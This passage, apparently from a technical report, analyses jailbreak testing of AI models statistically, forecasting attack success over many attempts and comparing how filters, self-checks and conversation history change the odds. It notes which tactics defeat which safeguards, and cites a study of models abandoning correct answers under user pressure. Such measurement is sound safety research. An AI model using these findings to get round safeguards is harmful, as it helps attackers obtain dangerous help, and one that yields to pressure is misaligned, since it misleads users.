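Testing the same request repeatedly requires fewer assumptions, because each request serves as its own comparison. The simplest way is to keep testing a request after an attempt succeeds. Suppose a tester makes 200 attempts at each request with an attack that doesn't adapt, and gets 100 successes across all requests. If each request has a constant p, every success is equally likely to fall in the first or second hundred attempts, so each half should contain about 50, give or take 5. If 70 fall in the first half, the safeguards have almost certainly hardened, however much the requests differ from one another.

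Testing sometimes has to stop at a success, for instance because the harmful answer would stay in the conversation and affect later attempts. The tester can then start again and record a second lifetime for each request. Alvarez, Borovičková and Shimer (2015) used two observations per individual in data on jobs and price changes, which let them estimate the model without assuming a formula for its parts and test its multiplicative structure, which they rejected. For safeguards, too, it would be unwise to assume that hardening affects all requests by the same factor.

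Account bans complicate the analysis because the requests that lead to a ban may also be the ones most likely to fail. *The identifiability of the mixed proportional hazards competing risks model* (2003) extends the theory to such competing events and to several lifetimes per subject.

Unlike economists, a tester of safeguards can also separate a request from its history. The tester can take the requests that survived 100 attempts from one account and send them from a new account in new conversations. If mixing caused the fall, the hazard stays low, because these requests are well protected whichever account sends them. If the provider had become stricter with the old account, the hazard jumps back up. The tester can also do the reverse and send untested requests of the same kinds from the old account. Their hazard should be at the original high level if mixing caused the fall, and low if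 the provider had become stricter.

A patch to the model would lower the hazard for both accounts and could be mistaken for mixing in the first experiment. To detect a patch, the tester can set aside a few requests on which the safeguard fails fairly often and send them at regular intervals from new accounts throughout the test. If p for those requests is 20% in the first week and 5% in the last, the model or its filters changed during the test.

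## Predicting failure beyond the tested number of attempts

Making 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests takes 1.59 million attempts. At 1.7 cents each, the price calculated earlier for Claude Opus 5.5, that costs about $27,000, compared with about $270 for 100 attempts at each request. Testers would therefore like to make only 100 attempts at each request and estimate the results of further attempts from those. To do so, they have to assume something about the hardest requests, because after 100 refusals a request with a p of one in ten thousand looks the same as one with a p of zero.

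The prediction for Claude Opus 4.5 depends heavily on this assumption. The two-group mix and the Beta curve fitted earlier, along with a third curve in the last row below, all match the model's published success rates at 1 and 100 attempts, but their predictions for 10,000 attempts differ widely.

| How p varies between scenarios | ASR@10 | ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 37% never fail, and the others all have a p of about 7.5% | 34% | 63% |
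| p follows a Beta distribution | 27.5% | 93% |
| p follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve | 23% | over 99% |

The measured rate at 10 attempts, 33.6%, is closest to the two groups but is little help in predicting the rate at 10,000. A forecaster has to choose a shape for the distribution of p and then check the forecast against a longer test, as several teams have now done.

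### A straight line on logarithmic scales

Hughes and colleagues forecast their Best-of-N results with a power law,

−ln(ASR@N) = A × N^(−B).

The capitals distinguish A and B from the a and b of the Beta distribution. Taking logarithms again turns the power law into a straight line, ln(−ln ASR@N) = ln A − B ln N. They averaged 100 shuffled runs, picked values of N evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, dropped the first five points and fitted the line by ordinary regression.

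For example, the attack success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, was 41% at 100 attempts, and −ln 0.41 is 0.89. With the exponent of 0.31 mentioned earlier, increasing the attempts a hundredfold to 10,000 multiplies this value by 100^(−0.31), or 0.24. The result is 0.21, which corresponds to a success rate of 81%. The measured rate was 78%. The exponent came from the whole curve, including the measurement at 10,000 attempts, so the 81% is not a forecast.

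To forecast success rates, Hughes and colleagues fitted the line to the first 1,000 attempts and extended it to 10,000. On text, the predictions missed the measured rates by an average of 4.4 percentage points. The image and audio tests ended at 7,200 attempts, and the errors were 6.3 points for images and 2.5 points for audio. On text, the success rate of attacks on Gemini 1.5 Pro rose by 20 points between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, so an error of 4.4 points is much better than assuming the rate stops rising after 1,000.

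Forecasts were accurate for models with low final success rates but consistently too low for models with high ones. When few requests survive, even a small error in percentage points can be a large relative error in the number of survivors. For a model like GPT-4o, with a final success rate of 89%, a forecast 4.4 points too low would put survival at 15.4% instead of 11%, overestimating the number of surviving requests by 40%.

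The test was also probably easier than a real forecast. Hughes and colleagues seem to have shuffled each request's complete record before taking the first 1,000 attempts, so the data for the fit would have included some successes that originally came after attempt 1,000. A tester who stopped at 1,000 attempts would not have had that information.

The formula also can't represent requests that would never succeed, however many attempts were made. With any positive B, the predicted success rate approaches 100% as N grows, whatever the data look like. Hughes and colleagues say the trend suggests that Best-of-N may eventually succeed on any request, but that this needs confirming at much larger N. The curve can't confirm it, because the conclusion is built into the formula.

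### A Beta curve anchored at 100 attempts

Feng and colleagues forecast ASR@1000 from only 100 attempts per request, with a method they call SABER. They assume that p follows a Beta distribution. For each request, the tester counts the successes k among n attempts. If p is a random draw from a Beta distribution, the probability of seeing k successes is

C(n, k) × B(k + a, n − k + b) / B(a, b),

where B is the beta function. A computer then finds the a and b that make the product of these probabilities over all requests as large as possible.

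Since survival under a Beta distribution is proportional to N^(−a) for large N, going from n to N attempts multiplies it by about (n/N)^a. This gives what Feng and colleagues call the anchored forecast:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^a.

The forecast starts from the measured success rate at n, so it doesn't need b and is less affected by any misfit of the Beta curve below n.

They tested it on all twelve combinations of three attacks, two models and two automatic judges. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests. They then drew 100 of the attempts at random, forecast ASR@1000 from those, and repeated the draw five times. The average error was 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 points for a naive method.

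The naive method takes k/n as the exact p of each request and averages 1 − (1 − k/n)^N. A request with one success in 100 attempts gets a p of 1%, and so a 99.996% chance of failing within 1,000. A request with no successes gets a p of zero and is predicted never to fail. The naive forecast of ASR@1000 is therefore practically equal to ASR@100. Its average error of 12.04 points comes from assuming, in effect, that attempts 101 to 1,000 produce no new failures, which makes it a weak baseline.

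This equivalence also gives the ASR@100 needed to check the formula by hand. Here are five of the twelve combinations. ADV-LLM and Jailbreak-R1 are language models trained to write attacks, and the random text changes are the ones Best-of-N uses.

| Attack, model and judge | a | ASR@100 | Forecast ASR@1000 | Measured ASR@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini, HarmBench classifier | 0.16 | 63.4% | 74.3% | 75.2% |
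| Random text changes, GPT-4.1-mini, HarmBench classifier | 0.37 | 77.2% | 89.4% | 92.6% |
| Random text changes, GPT-4.1-mini, language model as judge | 0.31 | 67.0% | 82.5% | 88.6% |
| Random text changes, Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench classifier | 0.81 | 81.1% | 96.4% | 97.6% |
| Jailbreak-R1, Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench classifier | 0.64 | 86.5% | 96.4% | 98.7% |

For ADV-LLM against GPT-4.1-mini, survival at 100 attempts is 1 − 0.634 = 0.366. Multiplying this by (100/1000)^0.16, or 0.692, gives a forecast survival of 0.253 at 1,000 attempts, which is a failure rate of 74.7%. The published forecast, an average over the five draws, is 74.3%, and the measured rate was 75.2%.

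Risk grows faster with N when a is larger, although Feng and colleagues write the opposite in their text. By their formula, ten times as many attempts leave 69% of the surviving requests unbroken when a is 0.16, but only 15% when a is 0.81. Their data agree with the formula. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the random text changes (a = 0.37) succeed less often on a single attempt than ADV-LLM (a = 0.16), but they overtake it by attempt 15 and are far ahead at 1,000.

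The mistake matters most when someone turns the formula around to ask how many attempts it takes to reach a given success rate T:

N ≈ n × [(1 − ASR@n) / (1 − T)]^(1/a).

For the random text changes on Llama-3.1-8B, with the HarmBench classifier as judge, this gives about 515 attempts for a success rate of 95%. The measured number was 484. For ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini it gives about 25 million. A reader who followed the verbal explanation would expect the attack with the smaller a to get there first. (Nobody should rely on the 25 million either. With an a of 0.15 instead of 0.16, it becomes 58 million.)

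### How far to trust the 1.66 points

In five of the twelve combinations in the average, the measured ASR@1000 was above 98%, so there was little left to predict. The largest error, 6 points, occurred with the random text changes on GPT-4.1-mini, where the curve was still climbing.

Nine of the twelve forecasts of the attack success rate were too low and two were too high. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency and leave its cause to later work. Underestimating is the worse error in a safety test because it makes the safeguards look stronger than they are. A small error in the success rate can also be a large relative error in the share of requests left unbroken. For Jailbreak-R1 on Llama-3.1-8B, the forecast success rate was only 2.3 points too low, but the forecast share of unbroken requests was 3.6%, almost three times the measured 1.3%.

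The same automatic judge scored both the 100 attempts and the outcome, so the errors measure how well the method predicts that judge's verdicts. The choice of judge made a bigger difference than these errors. For the random text changes on Llama-3.1-8B, the measured ASR@1000 was 97.6% with the HarmBench classifier and 88.0% with a language model as judge.

Feng and colleagues also give a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in *a* but treats ASR@n as exact. That is reasonable for a forecast about the same 159 requests. For requests in general, an ASR@100 of 63.4% has a margin of about seven points either way from sampling error alone.

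For a fixed total number of attempts, testing more requests with fewer attempts each can improve the forecast. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated a most precisely with about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 requests. With real data and roughly 8,000 attempts, the forecast error was 2.27 points for 40 requests with 200 attempts each and 2.15 points for 159 requests with 50 each. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, also fit success counts with a beta-binomial model, after finding that the usual ways of fitting these curves predict poorly from small samples. They recommend giving harder items more of the attempts. This makes sense for long-range forecasts because the safeguards will have failed on the easy requests long before N = 1,000, so all the uncertainty is in the hard ones.

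The Beta distribution itself doesn't always fit. By Feng and colleagues' own tests it was acceptable in nine of the twelve combinations. In the others, unusually many requests seemed to fail almost always or almost never. A pure Beta curve also rises to 100% eventually, like the power law. To allow for requests that never fail, Feng and colleagues suggest an extra parameter, π, for their share:

ASR@N ≈ (1 − π) × (1 − K × N^(−a)),

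where K is a constant that depends on a and b. The success rate then levels off at 1 − π.

Zhang and colleagues needed this extension to project their results beyond 100 attempts, because many of their requests had never failed, but it still did not fit. Their attack succeeded on nearly every attempt for one group of requests and only rarely for a long tail of others, and no single Beta curve has that shape, with or without a share of zeros. They report that the error came from the assumed mixture. Even where the extension fits, a hundred attempts are too few to distinguish very hard requests from impossible ones, so they give little information about π.

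### A log-normal spread and a drifting exponent

Biroli disputes that there is a fixed exponent. He describes each request by a barrier, E = −ln p, so a p of 1% gives a barrier of 4.6 and a p of 0.01% gives 9.2. If the barriers follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then p follows a log-normal distribution, and survival is the average of exp(−N × e^(−E)) over all requests. Biroli's full model has five parameters, but with one answer per variation of a request, only μ and σ affect the forecast. By parameter count, it is then no more flexible than a Beta distribution.

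The average has no exact formula, but there is a good approximation for large N. Let w be the number that solves w × e^w = σ² × N × e^(−μ). Then

S(N) ≈ exp[−(w² + 2w) / (2σ²)] / √(1 + w).

For Qwen2.5-3B with the HarmBench classifier as judge, Biroli's fit gives μ = 6.53 and σ = 1.16. At N = 10,000, w is about 2.19 and predicted survival is 1.8%, or about 7 of the 400 requests. In the separate test with 10,000 attempts, 5 requests had not failed.

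A log-normal distribution differs from a Beta distribution mainly in the hardest requests. Under a Beta distribution with a = 0.3, the share of requests with p below a small value x halves each time x falls tenfold. Under a log-normal distribution, each further tenfold step leaves a smaller fraction than the step before, so extremely hard requests are rarer. If the true distribution is log-normal, a Beta curve fitted to the first 100 attempts will overestimate the number of survivors later on. That would explain why Feng and colleagues' forecasts tend to be too low, although they have not tested this.

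The models differ in their local exponent, the percentage by which survival falls when N rises by 1%. It is constant under a power law. Under a Beta distribution, it rises at first and levels off at the parameter *a* once N is much larger than *b*. Under a log-normal model, it keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of N. These are Biroli's figures for Qwen2.5-7B, with the HarmBench classifier as judge.

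| Attempts N | Measured local exponent | Log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 3,000 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

A fivefold rise in the exponent is hard to reconcile with a fixed power law, but it is weaker evidence against Beta curves in general. A Beta curve with a = 0.7 and b = 130 would give exponents of 0.13, 0.30, 0.49, 0.62 and 0.67, a worse match than the log-normal model but not extremely far off. To tell the two shapes apart by the exponent alone, a tester would have to go well beyond 3,000 attempts and see whether the exponent levels off.

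The three curves are easier to tell apart by their forecasts. Biroli fitted each curve to data with up to 100 random variations of each request, then compared its forecasts with separate tests of 10,000 attempts. He measured the error in the base-10 logarithm of survival, so an error of 0.09 means that predicted survival was off by a factor of 1.23, and an error of 0.30 means it was off by a factor of two.

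| Model and judge | Log-normal | Beta | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Granite Guardian | 0.09 | 0.22 | 1.30 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench classifier | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, both judges must agree | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Granite Guardian | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench classifier | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, both judges must agree | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

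The log-normal curve is the most accurate in every row. The Granite results deserve the least weight, because most of Granite's flags were false alarms. On the 3B model with Granite, the log-normal and Beta forecasts also differ only after survival drops below one in a thousand, or less than half a request in a set of 400. The HarmBench rows are better evidence. When Biroli fitted the curves to a random half of those requests and predicted the other half, the log-normal forecast was again more accurate, with errors of 0.04 and 0.07 for the two models, against 0.15 and 0.21 for the Beta curve.

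Comparing these errors with SABER's 1.66 points doesn't show that a hundred attempts are enough to forecast ten thousand, because Biroli sampled 300 answers to each of the 100 variations. The log-normal fit therefore used 30,000 attempts per request, three times as many as the test it predicted. The experiment shows that the curve carries over to new variations, but not that using it would have saved a tester any attempts.

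The evidence also covers a narrow range of models and attacks. The forecasts to 10,000 attempts come from two small open models, and the attempts were varied by adding random noise inside the model, which users of a commercial assistant cannot do. When Biroli used the random text changes of Best-of-N on the 3B model, the fitted values of μ and σ changed but the general shape stayed the same. On a second set of 200 requests, with tests of 1,950 attempts, the log-normal curve was again the most accurate under Granite's verdicts. Under the stricter verdicts, the safeguards never failed on at least 86 of the 200 requests, and all three methods were about equally accurate. A test in which most safeguards hold gives little reason to prefer one curve over another.

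### Whether survival eventually falls exponentially

Researchers also disagree about the far end of the curve. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) finds that survival falls roughly as a power of N when an attacker only repeats a harmful request, but can fall exponentially when the attacker adds specially optimized text to it. The paper calls this prompt injection, but unlike the hidden instructions described earlier, the added text is part of the user's own message, and the user is the attacker.

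Their theorem starts from the chance that a single answer is safe, q = 1 − p. Suppose the best-protected requests have a q close to some maximum, which they write as e^(−m), and that the share of requests within a small fraction ε of that maximum is c × ε^v. For large N, survival is then approximately

S(N) ≈ c × Γ(v + 1) × N^(−v) × e^(−mN).

If some requests are almost perfectly safe, the maximum is 1, m is zero, and only the power law remains. If even the best-protected request has some chance of failing on each attempt, m is roughly equal to that chance, and the exponential factor dominates after about 1/m attempts. With m = 0.1%, that factor is 0.90 at 100 attempts, 0.37 at 1,000 and less than 0.0001 at 10,000.

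Halder and colleagues use a simplified model from the physics of disordered magnets to explain why added text would change m. In this model, possible answers form clusters, some of them unsafe, and the added text shifts probability towards the unsafe clusters. Some requests stay almost perfectly safe if the shift is weak, but a strong shift gives every request a minimum chance of failure. In their experiments, results for the small Llama-3.2-3B departed clearly from a power law under this attack, while those for a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to one.

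Biroli offers a plainer explanation for the exponential fall, namely that the test set runs out of requests. In a set of 400 requests, survival is an average of 400 exponential curves. Once the safeguards have almost certainly failed on 399 of them, what remains is the curve of the single hardest request,

S(N) ≈ (1 − p_min)^N / 400,

and that is exponential whatever the overall distribution looks like. The change comes at about 1/p_min attempts. On Qwen2.5-3B with Granite's verdicts it came at about 110 attempts, where the local exponent shot up from around 2 towards 100. With the HarmBench classifier it had not come by 10,000, and the fitted curve puts it near 20,000.

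Biroli tested the idea by drawing random subsets of the requests. Each subset followed the overall curve until its hardest request began to determine the result, which happened later in larger subsets. If every request had the same minimum failure probability, adding requests would not keep delaying this change. Under the log-normal fit for the HarmBench verdicts, the hardest of 400 requests should have a barrier of about 9.8, which puts the change near 18,000 attempts. With 40,000 requests, it would come at around 76,000 attempts.

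False alarms can produce the same pattern, because they keep the measured hazard from falling below a certain level, so measured survival eventually falls exponentially. They at least partly explain the early change in Biroli's results with Granite as the judge, since Granite raised false alarms on the hardest requests. Halder and colleagues also used a small language model, Mistral-7B, as their judge, and its false alarms could have had a similar effect.

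The theorem still holds. A finite set in which every request can fail always has a smallest p, so the exponential factor is real for that set. The disagreement is over whether the smallest p is a property of the model under attack or only of the list of requests. Comparing the curves with and without added text doesn't settle this, because an attack that raises every p also raises the smallest one. If p for the hardest request rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, the exponential fall moves from around a million attempts, where no one would see it, to around a hundred. Biroli's subsets are better evidence, but they come from random noise, and he doesn't claim that his model describes optimized text. Running the subset experiment on Halder and colleagues' attacks, with people checking the late failures, would do much to settle the question.

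Until then, the choice depends on what the tester wants to predict. For a fixed list of known requests, the exponential end belongs in the prediction, and an attack that makes it start earlier does break the last safeguards sooner. For requests not on the list, the smooth curve is the better guide because some of them will probably be harder than any tested.

### The most vulnerable of many messages

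The curves so far show how many requests survive, which at large N depends on the smallest values of p. A developer who worries about the first failure on any request needs to know the largest values. Adding twenty nearly unbreakable requests to a set of 400 would raise late survival by almost five points and leave the time to the first failure practically unchanged. Adding one request that breaks the safeguard on half of its attempts would barely change ASR@N but would move the first failure to within the first few attempts. A good estimate of a, which describes the Beta distribution near p = 0, therefore gives no information about the requests against which a safeguard is weakest.

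Jones and colleagues forecast that weakest point. They imagine a developer who tests a few hundred different messages before release and wants to know the highest p among the tens of thousands that users will send afterwards. They convert each message's p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar maxima, implies that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of messages scoring above ψ is close to a straight line when ψ is high. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. If the line is b − cψ, the score exceeded by one message in n is

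ψ(n) = (ln n + b) / c,

and converting back, −ln p for that message is proportional to n^(−1/c).

Suppose that in a test, the top message in a hundred has a p of one in a million and the top message in a thousand has a p of one in ten thousand. Then −ln p has fallen to two thirds of its value, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the line continues, each further tenfold increase in the number of messages multiplies −ln p by two thirds again. The top message in 10,000 would have a p of about 0.2%, the top one in 100,000 about 1.7%, and the top one in a million about 6.5%. Testers who saw no failures could therefore still predict that a message would work about once in fifteen tries.

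To measure such small probabilities, Jones and colleagues chose one specific harmful answer for each of 19 dangerous substances and computed the model's probability of writing exactly that answer. This takes a single pass through the model instead of millions of samples. They generated 100,000 messages per substance and used tests of 100 to 1,000 messages to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. They tested two 2024 versions of Claude and the corresponding base models, which had not been trained to refuse.

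The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. That sounds terrible beside Biroli's 0.09, but the quantities are very different. Survival is an average over hundreds of requests, while the highest p belongs to a single message, varies by chance from one set to the next, and can range over many orders of magnitude. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve for the scores ψ. (Biroli assumes a bell curve for −ln p, so the failure of the simpler method is no evidence against his model.)

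Counting only one exact wording as a failure is narrow, since a model can give the same help in many ways. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 messages and checked them for a key term. The error in the highest p was only 0.17 on the logarithmic scale. These messages had much higher values of p, because sampling a few hundred answers cannot measure rarer failures.

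Jones and colleagues also predicted the chance that a model gives at least one harmful answer when it answers each message in a set once. Their predictions for up to 500,000 messages, based on tests of 1,000, had an average error of 1.3 on the logarithmic scale, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method. This chance could be high even when no single message was likely to get a harmful answer.

The method is sensitive to luck because ten messages determine the line, and another test sample would give a different ten. It also relies on users sending the same kinds of messages the developer tested. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt, and they warn that real attackers may change their messages in response to what the model does.

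## Attackers who learn and conversations that accumulate

The formula S(N) = (1 − p)^N assumes that a refusal doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success (the hazard). Three common situations break that assumption. If an attacker sends near-copies of the same message, each further copy adds little chance of success. If an attacker learns from refusals, the hazard rises. In a long conversation, the model also reads the earlier messages and answers, which can raise or lower the hazard.

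### A hundred copies of one message

Suppose an assistant has a filter in front of it, a separate classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same text. The filter lets through 10% of the possible wordings of a request, and the model behind it gives harmful help on 20% of the attempts that reach it. A randomly worded attempt then has a p of 2%. An attacker who sends 100 different wordings, chosen independently, has an 87% chance of success. One who picks a single wording and sends it 100 times has only a 10% chance, because there is a 90% chance that the filter blocks that wording every time.

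If g is the share of wordings that the filter lets through and m is the model's failure probability on those, survival with different wordings is

S(N) = (1 − g × m)^N,

and survival with one repeated wording is

S(N) = (1 − g) + g × (1 − m)^N,

which never drops below 1 − g. The hazard for the repeated wording also starts at 2% but falls to 0.24% by attempt 11, since ten refusals are good evidence that the filter is blocking it. Solving 0.98^n = 0.90 gives n ≈ 5.2, so the hundred copies are worth about five different messages.

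Zhang and colleagues measured this effect on Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model. They disguised each of 100 requests in the same general way and made 100 attempts at each, either repeating the same text or changing the wording every time. They tested the model alone, with a separate filter, and with a self-check, an instruction to assess the message before answering it. The table gives the number of requests that succeeded at least once.

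| Attempts | No added safeguard | Self-check | Separate filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same text 100 times | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| 100 different wordings | 99 | 74 | 57 |

Changing the wording helped greatly against the filter (the 95% interval for the difference is 34 to 54 requests) but had no clear effect against the self-check (−2 to 16). With the self-check, the model writes its verdict and its answer in one randomly sampled output, so an attacker who resends the same text may get a different verdict. When Zhang and colleagues set the model's temperature to 0 in a separate round of tests, the number of requests obtained under the self-check fell from 59 to 16, while without any added safeguard it fell only from 96 to 83. They recommend screening messages in a separate step that always gives the same message the same verdict, though they did not measure how many harmless messages such a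 step would block.

Per-attempt rates don't show this difference between the safeguards. On Gemma-2-9B, another 2024 model, repeating the same text succeeded on 23 of 10,000 attempts with the self-check and on 444 with the filter. If every attempt in a test had been equally likely to succeed, the attacker would have obtained about 21 of the 100 requests with the self-check and 99 with the filter. The attacker actually obtained 12 and 10. With the filter, all 444 successes came from ten requests, about 44 from each.

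Counting distinct texts doesn't solve the problem, because a change matters only if it affects the filter's verdict. Zhang and colleagues compared paraphrases with random character changes, using the same number of distinct texts for both. The paraphrases got past one filter on 26 fewer requests than the character changes did, and past another on 33 more. A clean-up step they built to turn trivial variants into the same text merged none of them. So the same log of a hundred messages can amount to a hundred real tries against one filter and a handful against another.

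### Learning from refusals

Refusals can help an attacker who remembers them. Suppose there are 100 approaches to a request, one that always works and 99 that never do, and the attacker doesn't know which one works. If the attacker picks at random every time, the hazard stays at 1% and the mean number of attempts is 100. If the attacker crosses off each approach that fails, the hazard at attempt t is 1/(101 − t), which reaches 2% at attempt 51 and 10% at attempt 91, and the mean drops to 50.5. An attacker who can work out why an approach failed should do better still.

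Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested attackers with and without feedback on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1. The test used 7,826 harmful requests, and another AI model wrote the persuasive and adaptive attacks. Five language models from five companies judged every answer that a first scorer had flagged, and Franco counted a failure only if at least four agreed.

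| Attack | What the rate counts | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | Attempts | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive message, no feedback | Requests | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Adaptive search | Requests | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

Franco concludes that adaptive attacks decisively beat fixed ones. But the success rate for fixed templates is measured per message, while a search counts as one attempt however many messages it sends. Judging by its settings, a search that starts from one message could send up to about two dozen. At 0.17% per message, two dozen template messages would succeed on at most about 4% of requests on Opus 4.8, compared with 8.5% for the search. On Fable 5 they would succeed on at most 0.9%, compared with 5.0%. The search is still better, by a factor of at least two on Opus 4.8 and nearly six on Fable 5, but these factors are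 much smaller than the 50 and 140 obtained by dividing the published percentages.

Learning from feedback can't explain all of the remaining advantage of adaptive attacks either. The persuasive messages used no feedback, yet on Opus 4.8 they worked about 18 times as often as the templates. On Fable 5.1, one such message did nearly as well as an entire search. Much of the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks may therefore come from better writing.

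Franco also reports that successes come early, so further rounds gain the attacker little. This needs checking against the hazard in each round, which is the number of first successes divided by the number of requests still unbroken when the round begins. The search had at most three rounds, and Franco gives the number of first successes in round 1 for the two Fable models.

| Model | First successes in round 1 | First successes in rounds 2 and 3 | Hazard in round 1 | Average hazard per round, rounds 2 and 3 |
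|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 247 of 7,826 | 230 of 7,579 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Fable 5.1 | 364 of 7,826 | 306 of 7,462 | 4.7% | 2.1% |

Dividing by the number of requests still unbroken changes little here, because at least 95% of all requests remained unbroken after round 1. The hazard per round fell by about half, but the later rounds still nearly doubled the total number of requests broken, from 247 to 477 in one case and from 364 to 670 in the other. Three rounds are too few to show what a patient attacker would achieve, because by the last round the attacker had seen the answers from only two earlier ones.

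(The round counts are approximate. Their totals of 477 and 670 match neither the 393 and 685 failures that the judges confirmed nor the roughly 656 and 730 that the first scorer flagged.)

The hazard can fall even if the attacker is learning, because the weakly protected requests drop out first. The early successes in round 1 can't be due to learning, because the attacker has no answers to learn from yet. To isolate the effect of learning, a tester could randomly divide the requests that survived round 1 into two groups. The attacker would keep adapting in the first group, and in the second would start afresh with each message, ignoring earlier answers. A higher hazard in the first group would be due to learning, but Franco did not make this comparison.

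The difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is also uncertain because Franco attacked Fable 5.1 later, with a newer attacking model. Franco warns that this may account for part of Fable 5.1's higher rates.

Fable 5 also gave no answer to 44% of the persuasive and adaptive attacks, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. When Franco leaves out these empty answers, the adaptive search has similar success rates on both models, 9.7% and 10.1%. That comparison is useful for understanding how the models differ, but a survival curve should include the empty answers. They should count as refusals if a safeguard produced them, and the requests should count as censored if a technical fault did.

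### Three phases of an intrusion

Computer security researchers have studied how an attacker's hazard changes over time. *A Quantitative Model of the Security Intrusion Process Based on Attacker Behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) proposes that an attack has three phases, based on data from experiments in which students tried to break into a computer system. In the learning phase, attackers get to know the system and seldom succeed. In the standard phase, they try known methods and succeed much more often. Once those methods run out, they enter the innovative phase, in which they have to invent new ones and successes become rare again.

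In the standard phase, the times between successful intrusions were roughly exponentially distributed, which implies a constant hazard. The simple formulas for constant p should therefore work in that phase, with hours of work in place of attempts. But over the whole attack, the hazard would rise, level off and then fall, so an average might not describe any phase well.

The evidence is one set of experiments with student attackers on a 1990s system, and the phases are partly a hypothesis, but they are still useful for thinking about tests of AI safeguards. An automated attacker that starts with a library of known methods skips most of the learning phase. So did the attacker that Gray Swan had optimized on the coding scenarios before testing Claude Opus 5. If a test ends when the attacker's library runs out, it also misses the innovative phase. A tester who extrapolates the hazard from the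 standard phase to a thousand hours would probably overestimate how often attackers succeed, unless someone publishes a new method in the meantime.

### When the conversation itself changes the odds

In Topol's test, every attempt began in a new conversation. When attempts continue in the same conversation, the model reads everything written so far before each answer. An earlier refusal may make another refusal more likely, and a partly helpful answer may make the model more likely to go further. The hazard at turn t then depends on the particular conversation, so no single p describes it.

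Li and colleagues studied this kind of dependence in the test mentioned earlier, where the event was a model switching from a correct answer to a wrong one. They asked factual questions of models mostly from 2024 and 2025. After a correct answer, the user challenged the answer up to eight times, for example by claiming expertise or being rude. If the model never switched, they censored the conversation after the eighth challenge.

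An abrupt change in meaning from one user message to the next was associated with a much higher hazard of failure, with an estimated hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. A large total change over the conversation seemed to protect the model, lengthening the time to failure by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6. Li and colleagues suggest that models adapt to a conversation that drifts gradually.

At least part of the protective effect has a simpler explanation. Total drift is a running sum that grows with every turn, so a conversation that lasts eight turns accumulates more of it than one that fails at turn 2. A model fitted to totals for whole conversations can therefore make drift look like a cause of survival when it is a result. Li and colleagues also report that the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift failed early, after a median of 4.2 turns, which is hard to reconcile with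 a protective effect. The finding about abrupt changes has a weakness too, because the challenges came in eight fixed types and a large jump in meaning may simply mark a switch to a more effective type of pressure.

The accelerated failure time models predicted survival better than Cox regression overall, but two of them have an error of 0.000 at turn 8, the last turn. Perfect prediction is implausible, so the figure may come from how the scoring handled censored conversations. If so, the advantage over Cox regression is smaller than it looks.

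The hazard ratios don't apply to harmful requests, because giving in on a factual question is a different failure from giving harmful help, and developers train models specifically against giving harmful help. A tester can still use the same method, which is to record how each conversation has gone so far and estimate the hazard at the next turn from that history.

Li and colleagues also turned their model into a monitor, which estimates the chance of failure within the next two turns as

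1 − S(t + 2) / S(t).

In a test on 140 conversations, the safeguards failed in 88. The monitor raised an alert before the failure in 76% of those, typically two turns ahead, but it also raised one in 19% of the 52 conversations where the safeguards held. Its alerts would be much less useful on a public service. If one conversation in a thousand were heading for a harmful answer, only about one alert in 250 would be correct at these rates.

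Attackers can also start a new conversation at any point. Suppose the hazard is 1% on the first message of a conversation and 0.1% on each later one, because the first refusal makes the model more cautious. An attacker who sends 100 messages in one conversation has a 10% chance of success. If the attacker starts a new conversation after every refusal, the chance is 63%. If the hazard instead rises during a conversation, the attacker does better to continue it. A tester who always restarts will therefore miss failures that need a long build-up. Never restarting may make the safeguard look stronger than it is, because an attacker can avoid the model's added caution by starting a new conversation.

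### Hours of expert work as the clock

Hours of work measure effort better than the number of attempts when a person thinks for half an hour between messages. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, measures the working time needed to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a safeguard for many different requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse on the first system and more than 7 hours on the second, roughly 40 times as long.

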